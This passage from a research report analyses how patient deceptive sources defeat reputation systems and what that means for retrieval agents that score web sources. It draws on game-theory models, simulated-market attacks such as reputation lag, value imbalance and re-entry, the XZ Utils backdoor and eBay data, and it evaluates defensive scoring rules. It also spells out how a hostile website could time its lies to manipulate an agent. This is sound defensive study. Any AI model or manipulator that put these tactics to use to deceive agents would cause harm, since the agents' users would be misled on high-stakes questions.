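In each round the true answer is 0 or 1, and the receiver picks a number between them. An enemy sender scores the square of the receiver's error, multiplied by the round's weight. If the receiver's number is a distance $d$ from the sender's message, the enemy scores $d^2$ per unit of weight for telling the truth and $(1-d)^2$ for lying, so a lie scores $1-2d$ more than the truth. Once the receiver has caught a lie, it ignores the messages and picks 0.5, which gives the enemy 0.25 per unit of weight.

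The next table shows an enemy's total score over the first five rounds, calculated from these rules. The naive receiver believes that enemies lie half the time in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The strategic receiver has worked out how enemies behave.

| Round of first lie | Naive receiver, equal rounds | Naive receiver, fifth round counts five times | Strategic receiver, fifth round counts five times |
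|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 2.36 | 2.38 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 2.35 | 2.38 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 2.28 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 1.17 | 4.41 | 2.38 |

When all rounds count equally, the enemy does best by lying from the first round, even against a naive receiver, because every truth helps the receiver and in this game whatever helps the receiver hurts the enemy. But waiting until the fifth round to lie becomes better once that round counts only about 1.34 times as much as each of the others.

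Waiting gives an enemy no advantage against the strategic receiver. If every enemy waited until the fifth round to lie, the receiver would believe everything before that round and little during it, so enemies would do better by lying early. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, enemies spread out their first lies so that starting to lie in any round earns the same score. The receiver's distance from the message shrinks to 0.08 by the fourth round, then jumps to 0.35 in the fifth, even though the sender has made no errors. An enemy the receiver never believed would score 2.25, so a reputation adds only 0.13.

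People are less careful than that. Ettinger and Jehiel had students in Paris play the game for money, with computers playing the friends. In the main version, 28% of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, compared with a predicted 14%. They averaged 361 points over the first five rounds, while senders who lied sooner averaged 292. Among receivers who had seen four true messages, 57% followed the sender at least as closely in the fifth round as before, and 24% became more cautious. The cautious group could expect 695 points over those five rounds and the trusting group 615.

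Doubling the weight of the fifth round didn't make the tactic more common, although the theory predicts it should. Telling receivers what the senders wanted made little difference in the first two plays, but those receivers learned somewhat more after that. Ettinger and Jehiel can explain most of the pattern by assuming that about three-quarters of players are naive.

### When a lie can pass as a mistake

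Honest sources also get things wrong, so one false claim doesn't prove bad intent. *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to senders whose information is unreliable. Its example is an insider or market "guru" whose announcements move prices. Because honest forecasts sometimes fail, an opportunist can repeatedly distort announcements "without ever being fully found out".

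Honest sources also make errors, which makes a manipulator's lies harder to detect. Suppose honest sources get 5% of their claims wrong and a manipulator gives false answers 10% of the time. Even if the agent knows both rates and eventually checks every claim, each false claim only doubles the odds that the source is a manipulator, and each true claim lowers them by about 5%. If the agent initially puts the probability of manipulation at 1%, it needs about 220 claims, 22 of them false, before it considers manipulation as likely as honesty. If the manipulator gives false answers only 6% of the time, the agent needs about 4,600 claims.

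A manipulator that knows the subject better than most honest sources can avoid ordinary mistakes and lie in exactly 5% of its claims. Counting errors will then never expose it, and the agent's only clue is that the errors fall on high-stakes questions.

*Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) studies a sender who always wants the same response, such as a seller who wants people to buy whether or not the product is good. Many people who promote things online are more like this seller than like an enemy who wants every answer to be wrong. The sender can build a reputation by imitating a type that is mostly but not always honest. In the equilibrium that is best for the sender, it lies whenever the truth would hurt sales once its reputation is very high, and the receiver still follows its advice. At lower levels of reputation it mixes truth and lies, and in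 the computed examples it generally becomes less truthful as its reputation improves.

Such reputations don't last forever. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, modelled a long-lived player whose successive partners see only noisy signs of what it has done. The player is either committed to one way of behaving or free to pursue its own gain. If it is free, and the committed behaviour goes against its short-term interest, the partners' belief that it is committed eventually falls to zero.

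The reason is that a player with a strong reputation loses little from a small betrayal. After a long good record, one more bad sign hardly changes anyone's mind, just as one lie hardly lowers a high Beta score. The player therefore keeps cheating a little, and over time the betrayals form a pattern that exposes it. If partners could see every action perfectly, a reputation could last, because a single betrayal would expose the player and bring punishment.

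This fits with Benabou and Laroque's result. The receiver is never completely certain at any moment, but its doubts shrink over time, and Cripps and colleagues note that the manipulator in Benabou and Laroque's model eventually reveals its type.

The theorem has serious limits for a defender. It sets no time limit for the reputation to fade, and a patient player can get most of the benefit of a good reputation before it does. It also assumes that different behaviour eventually produces different signs. This assumption fails when an agent records only the number of errors and a manipulator makes exactly as many as an honest source. Finally, the theorem assumes that the player's type never changes. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations require a continuing source of doubt about who the player is, which on the web could come from websites changing owners.

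### A result that seems to contradict this

In *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016) studied trust systems in which advisors give yes-or-no ratings, for instance on whether a seller is reliable. They found that camouflage, or giving honest ratings and then lying constantly, is far from the most harmful strategy. This looks like good news for retrieval agents.

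They measured harm by how little the user learns. If $O$ is what an advisor really observed and $R$ is its rating, the information in the rating is

$$H(O) - H(O \mid R),$$

where $H$ is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Each observation is equally likely to be a yes or a no, so an honest rating is worth one bit. Wang and colleagues add up the bits over all ratings, and the attack that leaves the smallest total is the most harmful.

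The result depends on what the user can find out afterwards:

- **Blind users** never learn whether a rating was true. Honest ratings can't earn an attacker any trust from them, so pretending to be honest only gives information away.
- **Aware users** always learn whether a rating was true before the next one arrives.
- **General users** have a view on whether a rating was true, and that view is right with a fixed probability.

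When an advisor gives an aware user five ratings and half of all advisors are honest, a camouflage attack leaves the user with four of the possible five bits, by Wang and colleagues' formula. The result is the same however many honest ratings come first, even if the attacker lies from the beginning. The user already knows how attackers behave and only has to learn whether this advisor is one. After the first lie, the user knows this and can reverse each later rating, because a consistent liar is as informative as an honest advisor when there are only two possible answers.

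The most harmful attacker is unpredictable. It tells the truth slightly less than half the time at first, and becomes more likely to lie each time it tells the truth. In the same example, this strategy leaves the user with only about 1.5 bits.

Feedback still helps a great deal. Attackers can make ratings worthless to a blind user once they make up half of all advisors, but they must make up at least 31 of every 32 to do the same to an aware user over five ratings. Wang and colleagues' numerical results suggest that the threshold for aware users also applies to general users, as long as their hindsight is better than chance.

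### Why the results differ

Wang and colleagues count every rating equally, so an attack can be nearly harmless by their measure even when it succeeds on the most important question. Suppose a source correctly answers 200 questions with stakes of 1 each, then lies on one question with stakes of 1,000. The agent has received more than 99% of the information, but the question it got wrong carried 83% of the total stakes.

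The table shows the effect of unequal stakes by comparing the attacker's best strategies. For each round, it gives the probability that an attacker that hasn't lied yet tells the truth. The middle column is a calculation for a five-round version of Ettinger and Jehiel's game in which every round has the same weight.

| Round | Wang and colleagues, equal ratings, aware user | Ettinger and Jehiel's game, equal rounds | Ettinger and Jehiel's game, fifth round counts five times |
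|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| 2 | 47% | 43% | 54% |
| 3 | 43% | 36% | 61% |
| 4 | 33% | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In both models, the attacker becomes steadily less truthful when every round has equal stakes. If one round matters more than the others, the attacker instead becomes more truthful as that round approaches. The chance that it tells the truth four times and then lies is 1.4% with equal stakes and 13.7% with one important round. Whether the stakes vary matters much more than whether harm is measured in bits or in squared error.

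The other difference is how well the receiver reasons. Wang and colleagues' user knows the attackers' strategy and draws every correct inference from it. So does the strategic receiver in Ettinger and Jehiel's game, and in both cases a patient enemy gains almost nothing by waiting. The enemy gains a lot by waiting if the receiver naively expects past behaviour to continue. Camouflage is therefore a strong attack when the receiver is naive and some questions matter more than others.

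### Which assumptions fit a retrieval agent?

A retrieval agent is closer to the naive receiver whose questions differ in importance, since its questions range from opening hours to drug doses. An agent that uses the plain Beta score makes the naive receiver's mistake of assuming that a source's behaviour is steady. It is also more forgiving than the naive receiver, who stops trusting a sender after one lie. With the 0.9 threshold described earlier, an attacker needs to publish only nine accurate statements for each lie and needn't wait for one great opportunity.

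A retrieval agent also can't recover the truth by reversing a lie. If it knows that a claimed dose of 50 mg is false, many other doses are still possible. Exposing a liar therefore saves the agent from further harm, but it doesn't make the liar a useful source the way it does for Wang and colleagues' aware user.

A real manipulator probably loses less by telling the truth than the enemy in these games does. An enemy who wants every answer to be wrong loses something whenever it helps. A company that wants agents to recommend its supplement loses nothing when they get museum opening hours right, and its accurate pages may even earn advertising money. That makes a long period of honesty more attractive than the table of scores suggests. If the source can return under a new name after being caught, $V_{\text{exposed}}$ also rises, so the source loses even less by lying.

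Some of the models' assumptions overstate the attacker's advantages. A website's operator usually can't choose when an agent will ask the important question, and may not know how much depends on the answer. The website also competes with other sources, while the sender in these games is the receiver's only source of information.

The agent may also have some control over the stakes. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models players who choose how important each round is. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes start small and grow, so good behaviour now always protects something bigger later. In this model the receiver's motives are in doubt, not the sender's, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but an agent could still rely on a new source only for minor questions at first. This gives a hostile source a reason to stay honest only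 while larger stakes lie ahead, so an agent that gradually extends its trust to its most important questions also gives the source its best opportunity to lie.

The models probably fit retrieval agents worst in how they treat feedback. *The Confidence Game* (2026), discussing people who delegate work to AI, points out that most research on reputation assumes the receiver learns about the sender whatever the receiver does. A retrieval agent often has to check for itself. If it behaves like most of the models in Chen's escape games, a growing trust score raises $G$, because the source has more influence, and lowers $q$, because the agent checks it less. Lying then becomes more profitable and safer as the source's record improves, unless the agent keeps checking sources it already trusts.

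## How have reputation systems been beaten by patient attackers?

Game theory describes what a patient attacker should do. Simulated markets, an open-source software project and eBay provide evidence of what happens when someone tries it. None of these involved a retrieval agent, so they apply to one only by analogy.

### A market built for cheating

Designers of reputation systems had mostly tested them against sellers who cheated at random. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested five systems against sellers who were trying to beat them. Each simulated market had 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 sellers who cheated half the time at random, and 250 who followed a plan of attack.

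Each buyer needed up to five products a day and generally chose the seller with the highest score. Buyers paid immediately but didn't learn for 14 days whether the seller had cheated them. An honest seller earned 25% of the price as profit, while a cheat sent nothing and kept the whole price, so one fraudulent sale earned as much as four honest ones. Other conditions favoured the reputation systems, since buyers never lied in their reviews and could read everyone else's.

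The systems differ mainly in whose experience a buyer relies on:

- Tran and Cohen's system uses only the buyer's own purchases.
- The Beta system pools all buyers' reports and scores sellers with the formula given earlier, counting every sale equally.
- TRAVOS also builds on the Beta distribution, but a buyer asks others only when its own experience is too thin, and it discounts reviewers whose past reports were inaccurate.
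- Yu and Singh's system also puts the buyer's own experience first, and it records how much the buyer doesn't know separately from what it believes.
- Basic Trunits, Kerr and Cohen's own design, makes a seller put some of its reputation at risk in every sale.

Kerr and Cohen tried four attacks. The last column of this table gives a counterpart for each.

| Attack | What the seller does | Counterpart for a retrieval agent (analogy) |
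|---|---|---|
| Reputation lag | Sells honestly for 45 days, cheats for 15, then opens a new account | A website is accurate until agents rely on it, then publishes many lies before feedback on the first one arrives |
| Value imbalance | Is honest on small sales and cheats on large ones | A website is accurate on trivial questions and lies on high-stakes ones |
| Re-entry | Cheats from the first day, then opens a new account | A publisher lies from the start and moves to a new web address |
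| Proliferation | Offers the same goods through many accounts | A publisher runs many websites, so that an agent is likely to pick one of them |

The next table gives the average attacker's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's. A figure above 100% means cheating paid better than honesty. The first column shows the sellers who cheated at random, for comparison.

| System | Random cheating | Reputation lag | Value imbalance | Re-entry | Proliferation |
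|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 121.9% | 138.7% | 146.3% | 5,573.4% | 332.2% |
| Beta | 62.9% | 59.2% | 126.2% | 229.0% | 307.3% |
| TRAVOS | 57.6% | 73.8% | 225.1% | 310.0% | 318.0% |
| Yu and Singh | 82.4% | 269.7% | 199.9% | 263.4% | 491.8% |
| Basic Trunits | 0.0% | 101.2% | 35.3% | 291.7% | 520.6% |

Four of the five systems made honesty more profitable than random cheating, but each of the five lost to at least two of the planned attacks.

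The high figures are stronger evidence than the low ones because Kerr and Cohen chose the length of each phase arbitrarily and did not tune it, so an attack that failed might succeed with better settings. Each figure comes from a single example run, although they report that results were very consistent between runs. Two-thirds of the sellers were dishonest, which makes the exact percentages a poor guide to any real market. Kerr and Cohen defend this proportion by arguing that a market where cheating pays will attract more cheats.

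### Lying before the news arrives

Reputation lag is the delay between a bad act and its effect on other people's opinion of the culprit. In Kerr and Cohen's version of an attack that exploits this lag, the seller cheats for 15 days because the first complaints take 14 days to arrive. By the time its score falls, the seller is ready to abandon the account.

Against the Beta system, this patient plan earned slightly less than cheating at random. The first wave of attacks succeeded, but by the time the attackers came back under new names, buyers seem to have identified good sellers through their pooled reports, and they preferred those sellers to unknown ones.

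That result is less reassuring than it looks because the profit figures leave out the first wave of attacks, the one that worked. They cover only days 501 to 1,000 of the simulation, and an attacker on a 60-day cycle had completed eight rounds before then. A manipulator who needs to succeed only once, on a question with very high stakes, would care mostly about the first wave.

The protection also depends on buyers having someone better to choose. A retrieval agent may know several good sources on common medicines but none on a rare one. It also tends to combine sources, whereas these buyers chose only one, so a new website could gain some influence even when the agent trusts older sources more. An agent that did choose the way the buyers did would make it hard for honest newcomers to earn any record.

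*Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies* (Sirur and Muller, 2022) isolated the effect of delay. It simulated 400 users who passed news about one attacker through a social network. At each opportunity, the attacker could treat a user well, cheat a user or wait. A user refused to deal with the attacker once it knew of five more cheats than good deeds.

If all news travelled instantly, an attacker with no good deeds could cheat five times in total. If no news travelled, it could cheat each of the 400 users five times, or 2,000 times in total. Good deeds raise both limits, but by very different amounts. After 64 good deeds, the limit with instant news is 69 cheats. If everyone has heard about the good deeds and nobody hears about anyone else's bad experience, the limit is

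$$400 \times (64 + 5) = 27{,}600.$$

The attacker can get close to that limit only by doing all its good deeds first, waiting for the news to spread, and then doing nothing but cheat. Fast attackers that did this in Sirur and Muller's tests came close to 27,600 extra cheats. The fastest attacker gained only about 64 when it scattered 64 good deeds among its cheats. Sirur and Muller had already proved that this order beats any other under simple assumptions, including that users give old reports as much weight as new ones.

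The attacker also had to be fast. Its success rose most steeply around the point where its rate of action matched the rate at which all users together exchanged news. Slow attackers did little better than if news had spread instantly. Sirur and Muller accept that acting thousands of times faster than everyone else may be unrealistic where news travels quickly, but they consider it possible where news takes hours, days or weeks.

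Thousands of agents can read the same false web page at once, which gives a website an advantage over a seller in the simulation. Even a single agent can be exposed if it asks many questions before it learns whether the first answer was right. Suppose an agent asks 20 questions a day of a source with 200 confirmed truths, and feedback on each answer arrives after 14 days. With the 0.9 threshold described earlier, the agent will stop relying on the source when it learns of the 22nd lie. If feedback were instant, the source could tell only 22 lies, but the delay lets it tell another 280 before the agent learns of the 22nd, for a total of about 300.

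A stricter rule barely helps. An agent that dropped the source after one known lie would still have accepted about 280 lies, because it had no evidence of any lie during those 14 days. Sirur and Muller suggest shortening the delay or limiting how fast anyone can transact. A retrieval agent could apply the second remedy by limiting how many unconfirmed claims it accepts from one source at a time.

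### Small truths and large lies

The value imbalance attack beat four of the five systems. The attacker stays active and keeps its score fairly high by maintaining a minimum ratio of honest sales to dishonest ones. It cheats only on expensive goods.

Attackers in the Beta market sold 79.8% as much by value as honest sellers but made 126.2% as much profit. Fraudulent sales earn four times as much profit per dollar as honest ones, so about 19% of the attackers' sales by value must have been fraudulent, and buyers lost the money they spent on those purchases.

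TRAVOS did worse, although it is more elaborate. Attackers outsold honest sellers by 55% and made more than twice as much profit. Kerr and Cohen suggest two likely reasons. TRAVOS gives a reviewer's reports full weight only after the reviewer has proved reliable, which slows buyers down needlessly when all reviewers are honest. Also, once a buyer has enough experience with a seller, it ignores other buyers' warnings and has to discover any change in the seller's behavior for itself.

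A retrieval agent could make the same mistake if it stopped looking for outside evidence about a website that had given it good information. This danger seems realistic, because the agents in Chen's escape games checked a teammate less after it had built up a good record.

Basic Trunits held the attackers to 35.3% of honest profit because it changes a seller's reputation in proportion to the value of the sale. The Beta score can work the same way if the agent weights feedback by the stakes. If a source tells 200 truths with stakes of 1 and then one lie with stakes of 1,000, its score after the lie is 201/203, or 0.990, without weights and 201/1,202, or 0.167, with them. The weighted score stops the source from repeating the trick, but the agent has already believed the first lie.

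### New names and many names

A re-entry attacker needs no patience, yet it made more than twice the honest profit in every system. That includes the Beta system, which held off sellers who came back under new names in the lag attack. Those sellers planned to be honest for 45 days, so they could offer only goods they could supply. Kerr and Cohen's re-entry attackers offered everything because they never intended to deliver. Their offers crowded out the honest ones, so buyers took longer to find sellers they could rely on.

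By analogy, a publisher could put out so many pages on an obscure subject that an agent seldom reads a good source and never builds up a track record for one. The agent would then lack the protection that buyers in the Beta market got from known good sellers.

In a proliferation attack, a seller opens many accounts to win more of the sales that a system divides among equally rated sellers. If one honest seller and one rival have the same score, each has a 50% chance of a sale. If the rival has nine accounts, its chance rises to 90%. The attack works because new accounts are easy to open. These attackers delivered everything they sold, so a record of their honesty could not count against them, and they earned three to five times as much as honest sellers.

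Kerr and Cohen then let each attacker run the lag, value-imbalance and re-entry attacks at once through separate accounts. They left out proliferation because it was so successful that it would have dominated the results. Attackers' profits were 288.3% of the honest level against the Beta system, 577.7% against Basic Trunits, 613.0% against TRAVOS, 723.4% against Yu and Singh's system and 6,765.1% against Tran and Cohen's.

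The attackers didn't need to know which system they faced, because accounts using a tactic that failed sat idle at no cost while the others made money. Keeping a scoring rule secret would therefore be weak protection. A manipulator could likewise open several websites, try a different tactic on each and keep the ones that agents cite. The posting services that Liu and colleagues found would make this cheap.

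### Putting reputation in escrow

Most reputation systems lower a cheat's score after the damage. Basic Trunits sets a limit beforehand. Its name is short for "trust units", which a seller holds in an account much like money. Each sale works as follows:

1. The seller must have enough free units to cover the sale, and a more valuable sale requires more. Without them, the market's operator blocks the sale.
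2. The operator holds those units in escrow until feedback arrives, so the seller can't use them to back another sale in the meantime.
3. If the sale was honest, the seller gets the units back and earns some extra. If it was dishonest, the seller loses them.

Suppose a retrieval agent adopted this idea, and a source had earned one unit for each of 200 trivial truths. The source couldn't back a claim with stakes of 1,000, so the agent wouldn't rely on it for that claim. It also couldn't exploit a delay in confirmation to tell an unlimited number of small lies, because the agent would accept at most 200 unconfirmed claims at a time if each had stakes of 1.

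In Kerr and Cohen's market, random cheats soon ran out of units and made no profit. The weak point was the units that the operator gave each new account, because a newcomer without any could never make a first sale. Attackers used these units for fraud, abandoned the account and opened another. This let re-entry reach 291.7% of the honest level and the lag attack reach 101.2%, even though escrow is meant to stop sellers from exploiting delay.

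Established sellers can exploit the system too. A seller whose business stays the same size keeps earning units it doesn't need, and it can lose them on dishonest sales without cutting back its honest ones. Kerr and Cohen call these extra units surplus trust. A seller who is about to leave the market can risk all its units on dishonest sales.

Escrow would also be harder to run for claims than for sales, because a buyer eventually finds out whether a parcel has arrived, but an agent may never learn whether a claim was true. Honest sources would run out of units if the agent kept them until it had proof, but returning them whenever nobody complained would reward unnoticed lies.

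### The XZ Utils backdoor

These simulations show that patient attacks can work, and in 2024 one nearly succeeded against a large share of the internet's servers. It used XZ Utils, a free program and library for compressing files that many Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan helped maintain it for more than two years and then added a backdoor, hidden code that would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in.

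According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the attacker, Jia Tan, sent a first, harmless patch on 29 October 2021 and could change the project's code directly by 30 December 2022, about 14 months later. Jia Tan then behaved well in public for almost another 14 months before adding the main hidden files on 23 February 2024.

Most of Jia Tan's work on xz was legitimate. After the attack, the project's long-standing maintainer, Lasse Collin, reviewed Jia Tan's changes from December 2022 onwards and judged nearly all of them sound, though some had needed ordinary corrections, according to his notes on the project's website, Tukaani. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), explains in *xz backdoor* that removing the malicious files from the project's history would have meant dropping eight commits, or recorded changes. For comparison, Przymus and Durieux (2025) collected 1,020 commits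 by all contributors for their study of the attack, *Wolves in the Repository*.

The case also resembles value imbalance, because trust earned on routine chores in a small project gave access to a far more valuable target. Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan spent 2023 mostly on maintenance, such as translations and the build system. The target was OpenSSH, which controls remote logins on a great many servers. OpenSSH doesn't use the compression library itself, but several Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH in a way that loaded the library indirectly.

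Winning that access took pressure as well as a good record. In 2022 other accounts sent emails complaining about slow progress and pressing Collin, who ran the project as an unpaid hobby, to hand over control. Many of the addresses appear nowhere else online, and the *Timeline* concludes they were probably fakes. The emails also suggest that somebody was planning to gain control by the spring of 2022, which makes it less likely that an honest contributor later turned bad. An attacker might similarly invent users or websites to vouch for a source to a retrieval agent.

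As Jia Tan gained responsibility, they also gained control over the feedback. In March 2023 Jia Tan redirected reports from Google's automatic bug-finding service to an address they controlled. In July they made the service's tests run without a feature that the backdoor later used, although that change may have been innocent. The malicious code was in test files that reviewers had little reason to examine, and the script that activated it was only in the packaged releases, not in the public code repository.

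An agent could unknowingly give a source similar control by checking a website's claims against that website's own corrections page or a second site with the same owner. The manipulator can then decide what the agent finds out.

The attack's timing fits the cash-in condition from the game theory. In early 2024, developers of systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, were working on a change that would have cut the library's link to OpenSSH. The *Timeline* reports speculation that the attacker learned of this and hurried. If so, continued trust was about to become much less valuable, and the attacker had more to lose than to gain by waiting.

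The attack failed because the backdoor slowed logins. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes noticing that logins used an unusual amount of processing power and that a testing tool was reporting errors. On his machine, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it. By then, the affected versions were mostly in pre-release editions of Linux. Freund was investigating what the software did, and no review of Jia Tan's record had raised the alarm. More than a year later, *Beneath the Mask* (2025) noted that nobody had yet tried to detect this kind of behaviour automatically in other projects.

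### What eBay sellers do before they leave

XZ Utils is one extraordinary case, so it can't show how common such behaviour is. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) studied the feedback histories of many eBay sellers. They found that sellers receive more negative feedback just before leaving than they do on average over their whole time on the site, as the theory predicts for sellers who plan to leave.

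Complaints may also rise before a seller leaves for reasons other than planned cheating. Bad feedback may drive sellers out, and Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave. Or a seller might lose interest, post parcels late and then close the account. The eBay pattern is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate exploitation than XZ Utils is.

In the eBay data, people also reacted more strongly to a first bad mark than the Beta formula does. After a seller's first negative feedback, weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. For a source with 200 truths, the first known lie lowers the Beta score only from 0.995 to 0.990. Later negative ratings had much less effect on eBay sales, but they arrived 25% faster than the first. In an earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu explain this with a model in which a seller puts in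 less effort once its reputation has fallen, because it has less to protect.

The same early version describes "buying a reputation", in which sellers collect good feedback by making purchases. Paying promptly for other people's goods makes it easy to look reliable, but it is weak evidence that someone will deliver their own. A website could similarly earn trust by reporting football results accurately and then give false medical advice, if the agent kept a single trust score for both.

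## Does it help to forget old behaviour or to punish lies harder?

Under the plain Beta score, 200 old truths can cancel out 200 new lies. To fix this, designers of reputation systems have tried forgetting factors, which make old evidence fade; asymmetric updates, which make trust fall faster than it rises; and change detection, which looks for a break from past behaviour. Nobody appears to have tested any of these on a retrieval agent that stores trust scores, so the evidence comes from calculations, peer-to-peer networks, a Bitcoin trading site and teams of language models.

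### Two changes to the formula

Forgetting and asymmetry both fit into the Beta score with one extra number each. Let $t$ be 1 if the source's latest claim was true and 0 if it was false. The agent updates its counts of right and wrong claims, $r$ and $w$, as follows:

$$r \leftarrow \lambda r + t, \qquad w \leftarrow \lambda w + c\,(1-t), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{r+1}{r+w+2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the forgetting factor and $c$ is the number of times each lie counts. The plain rule sets both to 1. With $\lambda = 0.98$, a claim loses half its weight after 34 further claims, and a record of any length weighs at most as much as 50 fresh claims.

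The table applies these formulas to the source that makes 200 correct claims and then starts to lie. It assumes the agent learns of every lie immediately. The fourth column shows how many correct claims the source needs to return to the 0.9 threshold used earlier after falling to 0.5.

| Rule | Score after 200 truths | Lies in a row to reach 0.5 | Truths to climb back to 0.9 | Truths per lie to stay above 0.9 | Average score of an honest source that errs 5% of the time |
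|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.995 | 200 | 1,608 | 9 | 0.95 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.98 | 0.980 | 34 | 89 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Each lie counts ten times | 0.995 | 20 | 1,608 | 90 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.980 | 5 | 117 | Not possible | 0.66 |

Forgetting old behaviour makes a source lose trust faster, but it also lets the source regain trust faster. A source that has told 34 lies needs only 89 truths to regain the agent's trust, or 2.6 truths per lie. It would need 8 truths per lie under the plain rule and 80 under the tenfold penalty. In terms of the cash-in condition, forgetting narrows the gap between what a source can gain while the agent believes it and what it can gain after exposure, so a source that plans to stay loses less by lying.

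With both changes, a single lie takes the source below 0.9, but 39 truths bring it back.

### What honest sources lose

A forgetting factor of 0.98 barely changes an honest source's average score, but the score fluctuates more because it depends mostly on the last 50 or so claims. A source that errs 5% of the time would score below 0.9 about 7% of the time by chance alone.

The tenfold penalty does much more damage. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, derive the level at which such a score settles when a source is right with a fixed probability $\rho$:

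$$\text{long-run score} = \frac{\rho}{\rho + c\,(1-\rho)}$$

For a source that is right 95% of the time, with $c = 10$, this gives 0.66. That is no longer a trust score in the strict sense, since the source's next claim is still 95% likely to be true. To average 0.9, a source could make only one error in 91 claims.

A designer could lower the threshold to 0.6 to let the honest source back in, but then the source with 200 truths could tell 13 lies in a row, and after that one lie for every 15 truths. Over a long record, a threshold of 0.9 with a tenfold penalty is the same as a threshold of 0.989 without it. The penalty makes the agent stricter but gives it no new way to distinguish a liar from an honest source that makes mistakes.

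Forgetting can also depend on time instead of the number of claims. In Cairn, the reputation service for AI agents, Chard and colleagues let ratings lose half their weight every three days, and only fresh ratings from others can keep a score up. This suits online tools that break without warning. For a website that an agent consults a few times a year, it would erase nearly all of the track record. After 30 days without new ratings, the score of a source with 200 truths would drop from 0.995 to 0.54, while a source with ten lies and no truths would rise from 0.08 to 0.50 just by waiting.

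*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recommends reporting the uncertainty, $2/(r+w+2)$, beside the score. Uncertainty shrinks as evidence grows, so it separates a newcomer from a source with a long, mixed record. It wouldn't separate the two silent sources above, because fading has removed nearly all the evidence about both. The paper also recommends keeping the full history of scores, which would let the agent see that one of them used to lie.

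### Attackers who alternate

In an on-off attack, a source switches between good and bad behaviour to exploit any rule that lets trust recover. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (Kang and Wu, 2014) studied this attack among viewers who pass pieces of a video to one another. An attacker who sends one corrupted piece after every two clean ones keeps a Beta score above 0.5 indefinitely.

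Kang and Wu's replacement multiplies two terms:

$$\text{score} = e^{-\rho w} \times \frac{r}{r + \eta}$$

In this formula, $\rho$ sets how hard the rule punishes and $\eta$ sets how slowly trust builds. The simulations used values that halved the score after each corrupted piece. The score of an attacker who sent corrupted pieces half the time fell below 0.1 within ten exchanges. When the score was the share of clean pieces, the same attacker's score stayed above 0.5.

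This rule would be very harsh if applied to claims. An honest source with 57 right answers and three mistakes would score 0.12, and no number of further right answers could raise its score above 0.125. Kang and Wu therefore let bad experiences fade too, but more slowly than good ones. They also replace the single cut-off with two. A viewer always accepts pieces from a peer that scores above the higher cut-off, never accepts them from a peer below the lower one, and sometimes accepts them from a peer in between. This kept more honest peers in use when the network was dropping data, but fading and the middle band both give an attacker a way to regain trust.

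Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, tried to make the way back longer. Their score for a computer in a peer-to-peer network combines its behaviour in the current period ($R$), its past behaviour ($H$) and the difference between them:

$$\text{trust} = \alpha R + \beta H + \gamma\,(R - H)$$

The weight $\gamma$ is larger when behaviour gets worse (0.2 in one of the paper's tests) than when it improves (0.05). With that test's other weights, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.8$, the trust score of a computer with a perfect past falls from 1 to 0.6 if it cheats for a whole period, while the score of one with a terrible past rises only from 0 to 0.25 if it behaves perfectly for a period.

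The length of the system's memory greatly affected how much effort an attack took. Srivatsa and colleagues measured this effort as the average gap between how honestly a computer behaves and how much trust it receives. Attackers who switched between good and bad behaviour every ten time units needed almost five times as much effort when the system remembered 15 periods as when it remembered five. But an attacker who knows the length of the memory can switch at exactly that interval, so that the system forgets each bad spell in time for the next. Srivatsa and colleagues found that this took the least effort of the patterns they tried. They extend the memory by storing older periods in less detail, so that eight numbers cover about 256 periods. Waiting for the system to forget then takes more effort, though an attacker patient enough to last 256 periods can still do it.

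Akavipat, Al-Ameen and colleagues (2018) give the most encouraging analysis of alternating attackers. They study *ReDS*, a reputation scheme for peer-to-peer networks in which computers forward one another's requests. They calculated how often an attacker could sabotage requests when a user chooses between the attacker and one honest computer. After each result, the score moves a fixed fraction of the way towards that result, 0.01 for slow learning and 0.5 for fast learning.

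With slow learning and users who strongly preferred the higher score, the attacker could sabotage at most 7.1% of requests, and only by behaving well most of the time. With fast learning and the same preference, it managed only one attack. That failure roughly halved its score, and the user never picked it again, so it could not rebuild its score. When users only mildly preferred the higher score, the attacker could sabotage a substantial share of requests even with fast learning.

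These results depend on Akavipat and colleagues' assumption that the honest computer's score is fixed, which favours the defence because the computer is never penalised for its own mistakes. If its score could change and it made occasional mistakes, fast learning would halve its score too, and the user would go back to the attacker. A retrieval agent that used fast learning on sources with a 5% error rate would keep dropping good sources, and on a subject with only one good source it would have no good alternative.

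### Looking for a sudden change

The plain score ignores the order of claims. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* points out that detecting cycles of building and exploiting trust requires comparing short-term with long-term behaviour. Adding a second score with a forgetting factor of 0.9 would allow this comparison for the source in the table. After ten lies in a row, the long-term score is still 0.948, but the short-term score has fallen to 0.37. If the ten errors were scattered, the short-term score would usually stay near 0.88.

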